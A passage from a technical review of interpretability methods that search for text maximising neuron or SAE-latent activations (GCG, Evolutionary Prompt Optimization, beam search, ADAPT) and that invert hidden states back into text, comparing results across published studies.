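| ponte | (0.2, 1.4) | 2.9 | +2.4 | 3.4 |

The estimates are all too high, but the search uses them only to choose the shortlist. It keeps "ponte" because 3.4 is more than 3.1. "We walked across the bridge" scored nearly as well, but the objective does not penalise the change of language.

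Even a search that starts from a sentence will usually soon produce text that is not natural language. At the Pile's perplexity of about 40, each position has roughly 40 plausible tokens. On that estimate, about 480 of the 600,000 possible single-token swaps keep a 12-token text plausible, and fewer do once the following words have to fit as well. Each fluent swap would therefore have to be over a thousand times as likely to be selected as each garbled one for the search to select both kinds equally often.

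Getting from one sentence to another is harder still, because it usually takes several changes at once. A search that changes one token at a time can only turn "The dog barks" into "The dogs bark" by passing through "The dogs barks" or "The dog bark". Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem with important words that consist of two tokens. Adding only one of the tokens makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, although adding both would improve both. A search that penalises unlikely text gets stuck before reaching such a word. Without a penalty, the search can break the sentence freely, but nothing then leads it to repair the sentence.

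Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from the model's responses, then started GCG from its guess. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", one guess was "Describe strategies for making a city more eco-friendly.", with a divergence of 12.1. The two prompts mean much the same thing, but turning one into the other would require changing nearly every token. GCG instead lowered the divergence to 3.6 by keeping the middle of the guess and garbling the rest, so that it ended in "making a city more eco Ley í Hä czy".

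When GPT-4's guess was already very close, the search sometimes left it essentially unchanged. One example is a question about the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God", which had a divergence of 1.2 before and after the search. Across 100 prompts, starting from GPT-4's guess gave a lower divergence than starting from arbitrary tokens in 90% of cases. Starting from a good sentence evidently helps, but the search moves away from it when it finds a swap that scores better.

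If swapping one token at a time is part of the problem, larger changes should help. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ContextBench* with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which extends GCG by also rewarding fluency. Every 15 rounds, they froze the quarter of the tokens that contributed most to the activation and a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, then rewrote the remaining tokens all at once. They describe this as projecting the string back onto fluent text.

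Graham and colleagues compared the highest activations each method reached on 205 SAE latents, counting only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Most of the strings from plain GCG fell outside this range. The version of the search with rewriting reached a higher activation than the ordinary version on 60% of the latents and a lower one on 37%. A version in which GPT-4o proposed new strings every 50 rounds did better than the ordinary version on 57% and worse on 38%. These moderate gains may come partly from having a second language model suggest good text rather than from changing several tokens at once. They report that the search still often got stuck.

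### How well the gradient chooses

GCG estimates the effect of a token swap as if the activation changed linearly between the old embedding and the new one. The change isn't linear, and the two embeddings are often far apart, so the estimates are inexact. Cardoso and colleagues tested how useful the gradient is on 50 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. They took intermediate strings from the searches that produced GCG's best and worst results, and generated 128 new swaps for each string. Half of the replacement tokens came from the 1,024 with the best gradients, and half came from the model's predictions for that position.

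Swaps near the top of the gradient shortlist were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom. The top swaps did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so a top-ranked token is occasionally excellent. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the entire vocabulary instead, tokens with better gradients did raise the activation more often. The gradient thus seems useful for ruling out bad tokens but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

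The swaps drawn from the model's predictions also revealed a bias. Many that raised the activation had middling gradients, and a cluster had some of the worst. The tokens with the very worst gradients were mostly punctuation and formatting. GCG would never have tried these, even though the model gave them a high probability at that position and some of them raised the activation.

The length of the shortlist may also affect how far the search drifts. Thompson and colleagues report, from rough experience rather than a systematic test, that their search, whose objective included a fluency reward, converged faster with a shorter list but on much less fluent strings. A longer list presumably has a better chance of including a token that both raises the activation and fits the sentence.

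Because the search picks its candidates at random, two runs from the same string can take different paths. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 latents from the last three layers, weighted towards hard cases. For each latent, they ran GCG three times from a prompt written by the model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. Among the three runs from the same prompt, the best and worst final activations differed by a median of 20% of the latent's highest activation on real text. The model-written prompt had a modest advantage, giving the higher activation in 62% of configurations.

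Thompson and colleagues saw a wider spread, though their runs started from different random strings. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among strings with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. They restarted the search from one of its current strings every 30 rounds to keep it from getting stuck, but it still did. Some of what appears in a finished string therefore depends on the path the search took, so a token that appears in one run but not the next is weak evidence about the feature.

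### Searching between the tokens

Since a gradient is reliable only for small changes, it is tempting to make only small changes. A continuous relaxation does this by repeatedly moving each embedding a little way along its gradient and looking up the nearest token at the end:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad v_i = \arg\min_v \lVert e_i - W_E[v] \rVert$$

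Here $\eta$ is the step size. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) calls the last operation, a projection, perhaps the most straightforward way to interpret a continuous prompt. But it is the vectors before projection that produce the high activation. In the experiment on 924 BERT neurons, these unprojected vectors produced activations far above those of the best real words.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, point out that most of the embedding space contains no tokens, and they had to force their search to stay near real ones. They also clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. It was often a strange string such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" or "embedreportprint", which usually wasn't a member of the cluster. They suspect that these tokens rarely appeared in the training data. A vector in the empty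 middle of the space could therefore project to such a token just because it is the closest, regardless of the search's target.

Poerner and colleagues compared four relaxations on their image-caption model. The first adjusts the embeddings directly. The second adjusts a weight for every word in the vocabulary, but the weights can become very large or negative, which never happens with real words. The third forces the weights to be positive and add up to one, yet they can stay spread over many words. After conversion to real words, none of these three could compete with simply searching the captions. The fourth is the Gumbel-softmax trick:

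$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right)$$

where $q$ holds the weights from the third method, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. Leaving out the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02, so the input is nearly a single word. That is probably why this method beat the caption search: little changes in the final conversion.

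Bäuerle and Wexler tracked two activations during each run on BERT, one for the blend of tokens and one for the text formed by the highest-weighted token at each position. At high temperatures, the blend could reach a high activation that the text did not. The two activations converged only as the temperature fell, so much of the early progress came from blends that don't correspond to any text. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish.

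*Language Model Features* disputes part of this case. Cosine similarities shrink as the number of dimensions grows, so the low average of 0.24 that Poerner and colleagues found may mean little in a large model. In Llama-7B, an optimised vector whose nearest token was "calling" was much more similar to the embedding of "calling" than the embedding of "called" is. The post also reports that gradient descent on embeddings can recover a text exactly when the target is a full output rather than one neuron. But its own test on single GPT-2 tokens supports the usual view for neurons, because one gradient method missed the best token for all four neurons tested. It returned "for", "im", "G" and "$", while trying every token gave "ItemTracker", "watched", "Peb" and "(@".

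*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes a compromise between continuous and discrete search. The method keeps a continuous prompt, but at every step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the continuous prompt. Many small updates can add up until a different token is nearest. Because the score is always measured on real tokens, the search no longer favours vectors that score well but match no token. The result still need not be a sentence, because the nearest token in embedding space may not fit the words around it.

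### Slots that need filling

GCG usually keeps the number of tokens fixed. If seven tokens are enough to produce the target, a search over ten still has to fill the other three positions. When a token has no effect on the score, swapping in a word wouldn't improve it, so the random initial token can stay.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested whether every token was needed in strings optimised for an output rather than an activation. They used GCG to find 208 ten-token strings that each made Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation, then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. From one string that led to "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing.", they could delete tokens including "proper", "SP" and "184".

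Almost half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code or other non-linguistic material, compared with a quarter of those that couldn't be deleted. Searches over more than ten tokens only added more useless ones, while searches over fewer than ten usually failed to find the continuation. So the fixed length explains some of the clutter, but most of the tokens affect the output, including many that don't look like language.

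Their test also required an identical continuation. A researcher maximising an activation would instead count a token as useful if it raised the activation by 0.01, even if a reader could do without it.

### Letting the model propose the tokens

A search can restrict itself to tokens that the model considers likely, rather than correcting a garbled string afterwards. Beam search does this from left to right, without gradients. Cardoso and colleagues' version holds 128 strings at a time and extends each one in 32 ways, adding a single token sampled from the model's predictions each time. Of the resulting 4,096 strings, it keeps the 128 with the highest activation, and it repeats the process until the strings are ten tokens long.

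Beam search samples each token from the model's predictions of what comes next, so its strings should drift less from natural language than GCG's. Cardoso and colleagues do not report cross-entropies for these strings, so this is an inference from how the method works. Among the sampled tokens, the search still favours high activation over natural text. GCG reached higher activations than beam search on 56% of 486 latents. It did better in the early layers, while beam search did slightly better in the last ones.

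When a search builds a string from left to right and reads the activation at the last token, each new token becomes the one measured. Cardoso and colleagues note that if a latent responds only to "foo", the search will tend to produce "foo foo foo" instead of finding a context in which one "foo" has a greater effect. *Language Model Features* shows this repetition in a simpler search, which tries the whole vocabulary at every step and keeps only the best token. Two of its results for GPT-2 were "watched watched watched watched" and "Peb Peb Peb Peb".

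ADAPT combines the two approaches. It begins with beam searches in three separate groups, and these searches can also insert tokens in the middle of a string. Each group keeps its own best strings, so that minor variants of one early success don't crowd out everything else. The ten best strings then go through 25 rounds of single swaps. Each round takes its new tokens from either GCG's gradient shortlist or the model's predictions, chosen at random. A penalty for unlikely text grows gradually and has most of its effect in the later rounds.

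ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the latents, than Evolutionary Prompt Optimization on 79%, and than beam search on 84%. Human raters also found its strings easier to interpret than GCG's, but they are still not sentences. When Cardoso and colleagues maximised two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, they got "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The first two tokens seem unrelated to either subject, and the rest is a plausible piece of English.

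## Recovering a text from a whole hidden state

When a search tries to match the whole activation of a real sentence, that sentence is a known right answer, so failures are easy to recognise. They are harder to recognise when the target is a single latent, because a garbled string may be the best input.

Researchers first tried to recover text from embeddings. An embedding is the single list of numbers that a text encoder produces from a whole passage so that software can compare passages by meaning. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Song and Raghunathan recovered an unordered collection of words from such embeddings. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, Morris and colleagues, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), trained a model that starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it to bring the guess's embedding closer to the target.

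In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) constructed texts that were unrelated to a target but that models still scored as similar to it. The two findings are compatible, because an embedding can be distinctive enough to identify the passage it came from and still have unrelated text close by. The text a search returns therefore depends on how close the match has to be and where the candidate texts come from. With a language model, which computes an activation for every token, it also depends on how many of those activations the searcher has.

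### An activation for every token

Słowikowski and Majewski gave their search the weights of GPT-2 small, its vocabulary, and the last-layer activation at every position of a hidden ten-token prompt. Like SipIt, the search works from left to right, so it solves for only one unknown token at a time. But SipIt turns its working vector into a real token at every step and stops as soon as one fits, while this search uses continuous numbers until the end.

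At each position, the search uses a proxy vector in place of the unknown token's embedding, starting with either zeros or the embedding of a random token. The model processes the tokens recovered so far, followed by the proxy, and the search compares the resulting activation with the target. It then uses the gradient to adjust the proxy and reduce the mean squared difference, repeating this process up to 1,000 times in the standard setting.

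It then lists the 2,000 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the proxy and runs the model on them in order of distance, choosing the first one that reproduces the target activation within a small tolerance. If none does, it chooses the nearest token. It never revisits the choice in either case.

| Steps per token | Candidate tokens | Source of prompts | Recovered exactly | Mean similarity to the original |
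|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% | 0.711 |
| 600 | 100 | C4 (web pages) | 35% | 0.800 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% | 0.918 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% | 0.994 |

The similarity score compares the two texts character by character, and identical texts score 1. Much of the most thorough setting's success comes from trial and error, since its 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. With the same 2,000 steps but only 2,000 candidates, the search recovered about 84% of the prompts. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most thorough setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. All of these figures are for one small model and one prompt length. How the rates change with either is an open question, although later positions were already harder to recover than earlier ones within ten tokens.

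Failed recoveries still looked much like the original. The averages in the third row imply a similarity of about 0.75 for these prompts. Most of the errors were in the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, while names, technical terms and digits were nearly always recovered. The search has to distinguish common function words by their embeddings, which lie so close together that a slight error in the proxy can rank the wrong word first. It doesn't use the fact that these words are easy to predict from context. A wrong token also changes the context for every later position, so one error can lead to others.

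The incorrectly recovered texts did not reproduce the target activations. When every token was right, the activations matched almost to the limits of the computer's precision. After a wrong token, the accumulated error jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. An attacker could therefore tell that a recovery had failed without seeing the original text.

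### Vectors that match and tokens that may not

*Sentence Representation with Language Models*, an online write-up of experiments on GPT-2, describes a search that uses the activations at every position but makes no such check. It adjusts the embeddings at all positions together until a layer's output is close to the target, then converts the embeddings to tokens. To decide how close a result had to be, the author added a little random noise to the original sentence's embeddings, which usually left GPT-2's next word unchanged, and measured how far the layer's output moved. A result had to be closer to the target than that distance.

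With an untrained GPT-2 cut down to its first layer, a search of 1,000 steps or more could recover "The sky is blue." exactly. With two untrained layers, one result was "The sky is tragedies." Recovery was worse with the trained model. When the target was "This is a prompt sentence.", a search using its first layer returned "srfAttachPsyNetMessage Marketable srfAttach srfAttachPsyNetMessage". With GPT-2 XL, which is about 13 times larger, the search met the standard after only 20 steps, and the results were less repetitive but no more readable.

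Another experiment started from the sentence itself. At each step, it randomly shifted some of the numbers in the embeddings and used gradients to adjust the rest to keep the output nearly the same. "The sky is blue." became "elsius sky is blue." and eventually "elsius skyelsiuselsius."

The gibberish shows that a trained layer gives nearly the same output for many sets of vectors, most of them far from the embeddings of any sentence. The write-up concludes that trained language models cannot tell gibberish from language, but the experiments don't show this, because the close match is for the optimised vectors, not the tokens nearest to them. Running the model on "srfAttachPsyNetMessage Marketable" and the rest might give a very different activation. Słowikowski and Majewski ran this kind of check, and it immediately revealed their wrong tokens. Fragments like "PsyNetMessage" also resemble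 "SolidGoldMagikarp" and the other odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found nearest to the centres of embedding clusters.

### A single position

Someone with only the activation at the last position can't confirm the tokens one by one. Zhao and colleagues replaced the search with a trained system. A small network, the adapter, converts the activation into several vectors the size of token embeddings. A second language model takes these vectors as part of its prompt and generates a text. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on 640,000 short Wikipedia passages, each paired with the activation at its last position, and left the second model unchanged in most experiments.

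On new 16-token passages, the system recovered roughly half of the tokens. Word overlap with the original, on a 0-to-1 scale, ranged from 0.46 for activations from Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. The system preserved the topic much better, and a language model acting as judge rated topic preservation at 0.86 to 0.92. The system recovered the most words from Gemma's activations, but it preserved the names of people and things better from Mistral-7B's (0.75 for Mistral, 0.64 for Gemma). With longer passages, the share of recovered tokens fell, but the meaning was still preserved relatively well.

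Some of this could be good guessing by the model that writes the text. But a 3-billion-parameter model did as well as a 72-billion-parameter one, so general knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the result. A harder problem is that these scores compare only texts, and a good paraphrase may still produce an activation some distance from the target.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, did compare activations. They took 64 activations from layer 42 of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each from a single position in a web page, and ran GCG and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization on each one, starting from 32 random tokens. They subtracted the model's average activation from the target and from the activation at each position in a string, then scored the string by the highest cosine similarity between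 the target and any position. The original passage scores 1.

GCG averaged 0.39 and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization 0.40. The best passage from ten million tokens of ordinary web text averaged 0.56. A language model that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained to write text for a given activation averaged 0.81, taking the best of eight attempts. The gap is large, though the comparison is a little unfair to GCG and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which optimised the similarity without subtracting the average.

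GCG's strings were about as improbable as random tokens. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization brought the perplexity down to about 136 and matched the target equally well. Ordinary passages matched these targets better than the garbled strings did, but the searches failed to find them.

Even these poor matches reflected some of the original passages' themes. One target was the activation at "In", the first word of a new sentence in a passage on essay writing that stressed the importance of context. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization found "In literature. Inherent in the word literature is", with a score of 0.61, which contains both the subject and the target's final word, "In". Another passage was about breast milk and broke off after "milk from different mothers contained". The search returned "a transition zone containing both Tropical species", with a score of 0.32, from which a reader could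 recover the verb but not the subject of milk.

The trained model's best text for the same passage scored 0.88 and ended "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". It kept the mothers, the contrast between them, and the verb, but changed the milk to guts. The new sentence means something different from the original yet leaves the model in a similar state, which raises the question of which of its details the activation determined.

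### Neighbours instead of one answer

A single text cannot show which of its details the activation encodes, because they all look equally significant. *InversionView* (2024) therefore infers what an activation encodes from the whole set of inputs that produce similar activations. The activation probably encodes the details that stay the same across the set and not those that vary freely.

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, turned this into a method with a numerical test. For a target activation $\hat z$, they give each text $x$ a probability that depends on how close its activation $z(x)$ is:

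$$P(x;\hat z) \propto k\big(d(z(x),\hat z)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, usually based on cosine similarity, and $k$ is a function that shrinks as the distance grows, such as a bell curve. The width of $k$ sets the tolerance. Drawing texts at random and keeping the close ones would take far too long, so Luo and colleagues trained a generator to produce them directly.

They first trained GPT-2 small on prompts for one task and froze it. They then added layers that feed an activation into the model at each step of writing, and trained these layers to reproduce the prompt the activation came from. With exact activations, the generator learned to return only the original prompt, so they added random noise to each activation during training. If two prompts have activations closer together than the noise, the generator can't reliably distinguish them, so it learns to divide its probability between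 them and can then write other prompts with nearby activations.

One test prompt was "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary give a drink to", which the model should continue with "John". Luo and colleagues used the outputs of individual attention heads at the final "to" as targets. Attention heads are the units that carry information between positions. For one head in layer 9, one neighbour has Mary about to give John a drink in a garden, another has Elizabeth about to hand him a drink at a hospital, and a third has Kevin about to give him a computer.

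In all ten texts that Luo and colleagues print for this head, John is always about to receive something, while the place, the gift and the giver vary. Someone who saw only the text about Elizabeth might think the head had something to do with hospitals. For a head in layer 7, Mary is the giver in all ten texts and the other name varies. For another head in layer 9, both names vary and ten of the eleven texts mention a drink, though this seems useless for predicting the next word.

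Researchers can test such a reading by writing a rule that labels each text, for example with the name of the receiver. The feature consistency rate is the share of neighbours that get the same label as the original, averaged over many originals. If nine of ten neighbours still have John as the receiver, the rate for that target is 0.9. Earlier researchers, using different methods, had already identified the five heads with the highest rates for the receiver's name as heads that copy names to the output or suppress them.

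Luo and colleagues also measured how often the generator's texts produced activations beyond a fixed maximum distance from the target. This happened for 3.5% of its texts, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView*'s generator. On the most difficult head, the rate was still 31.7%, compared with 60.5% for *InversionView*'s.

Another experiment included a check that didn't depend on the generator. Gemma-2-2B read three examples of a translation, such as English to French, and then a word to translate. In the outputs of the attention layers, neighbours began to share the same language pair around layer 13, but shared the word itself only from about layer 16. Luo and colleagues then copied the model's internal state at a given layer into a run on a second prompt, which had a different word and no examples. The model translated the second prompt's word correctly when the state came from a layer between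 these two points, but tended to produce the translation of the first prompt's word when it came from a later layer. This is the expected result if the neighbours correctly showed when each piece of information arrived.

Most of these targets are smaller than a whole activation, but one test used full residual-stream activations of Gemma-2-2B. At every layer tested, the generator identified which attribute a prompt asked about, such as the language or the continent of a city, more accurately than SAE latents did. Luo and colleagues say that the method works reliably only on inputs of up to tens of tokens, and that people still have to propose the features to test. The 2026 version of *InverseScope* extends the method to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike the training data.

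### What a generator never writes

A set of neighbours is better evidence than one string only if the generator could have written something else. The noise in training gives it activations from prompts in its training set, so the distribution it learns is closer to

$$P_{\text{gen}}(x \mid \hat z) \propto \pi(x)\, k\big(d(z(x),\hat z)\big)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of the text among the training prompts. In the experiment with John and Mary, every training prompt had two people, a place and a gift. All the neighbours are therefore about giving, whatever the activation encodes. The consistency rate for "someone gives something" would be 1 even for a head that carried no information at all. John's name is more informative, because the training prompts used many names.

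The same factor, $\pi(x)$, is practically zero for a garbled string, so the generator won't write one even if its activation is identical to the target. Luo and colleagues report very few nonsensical outputs, which reflects the training data as much as the activation. They checked each text by running the model on it, which confirms that some fluent texts have activations close to the target but can't show that no garbled texts do.

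A generator trained on general web text is less constrained, but it also tends to produce certain content regardless of the activation it is given. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave theirs a direction that represents structured lists, all 64 of its texts were lists, but the items were political, and a language model asked to guess the concept based its answer on the politics. A simple precaution is to run the generator on unrelated activations as well and disregard any content that appears just as often in those texts.

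Their generator, trained only on English text, also sometimes changed language. For activations from Czech passages, a language classifier recognised only 60% of the generator's best texts as Czech, compared with 85% of the closest passages from a Czech corpus. The classifier may be unreliable on such short texts, but for one Czech passage about computer terminals, the generator wrote mostly in Polish and still scored 0.83. Some of the mixing of languages in optimised strings may therefore reflect the target, if the activation encodes a passage's topic more strongly than its language.

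### When the text drifts

| Experiment | Known activations | Required match | Source of candidates | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Every position, last layer | Nearly exact, on real tokens | Whole vocabulary | The original, sometimes with wrong small words |
| *Sentence Representation with Language Models* | Every position, one layer | Loose, on vectors | Any vectors | Gibberish from trained models |
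| Zhao and colleagues | Last position, one layer | None | Language model | Half the tokens, usually the right topic |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, token search | One position, one layer | As close as possible | Token swaps | Fragments, some of them related |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues, generator | One position, one layer | As close as possible | Language model | Fluent sentences with similar endings |
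| Luo and colleagues | Last position, usually part of one layer | Adjustable distance | Language model trained on one task | Fluent prompts that share a feature |

A search can return a sentence without any preference for natural language if it has an activation for every token and strictly checks real tokens against those activations. SipIt does this, and it recovers random tokens just as reliably. The search in the GPT-2 write-up also had an activation for every token, but it returned gibberish because it accepted a loose match and never tested the tokens.

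When the target is the activation at a single position, all the fluent results come from systems that write fluently whatever the target is. The token searches had no built-in bias toward fluency, but they matched the target so poorly that their garbled output is weak evidence about which texts are closest to it. The experiments therefore don't show whether most strings whose activations lie at a given distance from a sentence's activation are sentences or garble.

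One way to find out would be to start GCG from the generator's best text instead of random tokens. If the similarity rose from 0.88 towards 1 while the text became garbled, some garbled strings would be closer to the target than the best fluent text found so far. Melamed and colleagues saw this when they matched outputs, but a whole activation is a much stricter target, so the result could well be different.

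## Maximising one feature: what readers find in the strings

When the target is a single neuron or SAE latent, there is no original text to compare a string with. The search measures how strongly the string activates the feature, but someone has to read it to judge whether it shows what the feature responds to. Researchers have published many such strings with their own comments, but only Cardoso and colleagues seem to have had people rate them systematically. Most of the published strings come from Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (Thompson and colleagues, January 2024) or later versions of it.

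### A curve of strings instead of one

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization swaps tokens the way GCG does, but it subtracts a fluency penalty from the activation:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, $H(t)$ is the cross-entropy per token, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search trades for more predictable text. Suppose a fluent string has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4, and a garbled string has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 9. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the fluent string scores 4.6 and the garbled string scores 7.1. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 changes the scores to 1 and −1, so the fluent string now ranks higher.

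The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the feature and on how much garble a reader will tolerate. Thompson and colleagues therefore keep a population of eight strings, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, the search makes 32 variants of each string by changing one token, then keeps the variant that scores best for each $\lambda$ out of all 256. The same variant can be kept for several values of $\lambda$, so a good variant can spread through the population. When Thompson and colleagues prevented this, the search did much worse.

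The search returns strings along a Pareto frontier, from fluent strings with low activations to garbled strings with high ones. No string on the frontier is worse than another in both fluency and activation. Plain GCG is the special case with one string and $\lambda = 0$.

Every 30 rounds, the search restarts by drawing a random value of $\lambda$, keeping the string that scores best under it, and discarding the other seven. This makes the curve much worse at first, but about ten rounds later the strings are usually better than before at every level of fluency. A full run of 300 rounds takes around 200 seconds on one graphics card for a 12-token string.

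### Reading along the curve

Thompson and colleagues first tried the method on outputs. For the target "dog", they maximised the logit of "dog", which is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities, minus the highest logit of any other token. A positive difference means that "dog" is the model's top prediction. They rejected any string that contained "dog", because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. These are four of the seven strings on the combined curve from two runs:

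| Logit difference | Perplexity | String |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The |

Even the most fluent string starts with "animaux", French for "animals". After this string, the model still gives some other word a higher probability than "dog". Changing the last word from "a" to "your" makes "dog" the top prediction and hardly affects the perplexity.

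The two fluent strings work like fill-in-the-blank questions, which a reader can answer much as the model does. The last string has no sensible sentence for "dog" to complete, but it contains the word "canine", which names the animal. Most of the garbling also does very little to raise the odds of "dog". Between the third and fourth strings, perplexity rises ninetyfold, while the odds of "dog" against the runner-up go from about 26 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

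Readers can also guess "grand" from its results. After "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", a reader may well think of a grand opening. For "AI", the strongest string ends "Conversely to real players the", which hints at computer-controlled opponents in a game, though few readers would guess the connection without help.

When the target is a neuron inside the model, the reader has no missing word to fill in. Thompson and colleagues ran the method once on each of six neurons, which they picked by number rather than for being interesting. For one neuron in layer 17, a fairly fluent string was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03. The strongest string was "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", at 3.62. The two strings share almost no words, but The CW, ABC and USA are American television networks, and *24*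 is a television series. A reader could probably guess "television" from the garbled string alone.

The other strings on the curve help show what the layer 12 neuron behind "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" responds to. Their openings range from "KESTON" to "TeV. Yet our own modest sum", but all seven contain "not", "entirely" and "escaped", and all end in "un". The neuron may respond to the start of a word like "unscathed". However, all seven come from a single run, and each restart keeps only one string, so they may share words simply because they derive from the same string. Strings from separate runs would be better evidence.

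Another way to find the important tokens is to change them, which helps readers avoid building theories on tokens that have no effect. Thompson and colleagues replaced each token in a finished string with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. For a layer 2 neuron, only tokens near the end mattered much, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens.

### The "example" neuron and a neuron nobody could read

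Thompson and colleagues studied the "example" neuron in much more depth. One of the fluent results from their 60 runs was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, slightly below the average for real text. The string with the strongest activation was "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example,", with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16.

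Other runs ended in "eg", "i.e", "so if", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "Exsample" and "For exampl,". Some strings combined several of these, as in "(ie example, if". The text before the key phrase was about cookies in one string, tissue staining in another and phone numbers in a third. Comparing so many independent runs makes it clear that the phrase matters, not the subject.

Thompson and colleagues compared these strings with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the passages did. The misspellings and stacked phrases did not change the basic interpretation of the neuron, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have provided many of the same insights. The search did add detail about which variants activate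 the neuron.

Thompson and colleagues chose this neuron for close study and selected which strings to print. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 was harder to interpret. The search again found strings with higher activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. But some strings contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", others contained list numbers such as "1:", and "depending" also had a strong effect. They could not work out what the neuron does.

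This may be due more to the neuron than to the search. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a reader can't find a single theme, however good the string is. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are a fairer test, because researchers train SAEs hoping that each latent will have one meaning.

### Strings for SAE latents

In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied a modified version of the method to latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They had already labelled the Gemma latents from dataset examples, and they report that the strings mostly matched what they expected from those examples. They show every latent they chose to try, except two whose strings were too offensive to publish, so they did not select only the successes.

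In one case, the strings led researchers to doubt their own interpretation of a latent. They had labelled it "something is prohibited", but the strings were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that the label was probably wrong. This doesn't prove that the new label is right, because the search could also have found an unusual trigger for a latent that does respond to prohibitions. Testing the latent on new sentences about meetings and about bans would settle the question.

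Not every string was helpful. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", some of the strongest strings just repeated "quite", which made the theme obvious. For a latent that responds to repeated tokens, one of the strongest strings contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", which did not repeat and might mislead a reader who had only that string. Shabalin and colleagues suspect that the search picked this token because it has a large direct effect on the model's output scores, not because it fits the pattern.

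Graham and colleagues tested far more latents in *ContextBench*. They chose the latents by hand to vary in three properties: how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to one token or a whole passage. The range covers both a latent for semicolons and one for German text, for example. The latents come from two models, but the detailed results are for the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. Each search started from random snippets of web text and produced strings of 36 tokens.

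Besides the plain search, they ran the versions assisted by GPT-4o and LLaDA. For comparison, Graham and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write activating text without any search, after showing it a published description of the latent and its top dataset examples. They divided every activation by the highest one recorded in the dataset and considered only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

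| Source of text | Average relative activation | Latents with any text in the fluency range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Prompt Optimization | 3.11 | 101 |
| The same, with GPT-4o | 3.56 | 101 |
| The same, with LLaDA | 3.79 | 101 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 99 |

GPT-4o was given descriptions of what the latents supposedly respond to, but its texts reached less than half of the dataset maximum. So writing clearly about a latent's theme is a poor way to maximise the latent. Either the descriptions miss something, or the strings reach high activations by means that have little to do with the theme, and we can't tell which from an activation score.

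Graham and colleagues show one latent whose description misled GPT-4o, whereas the search produced strings full of the number "1", which is mostly what the latent responds to. For another latent, the top dataset examples were about recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past, which suggests a broader theme than the examples did. These are individual cases, and the benchmark does not score whether a string leads to a better description.

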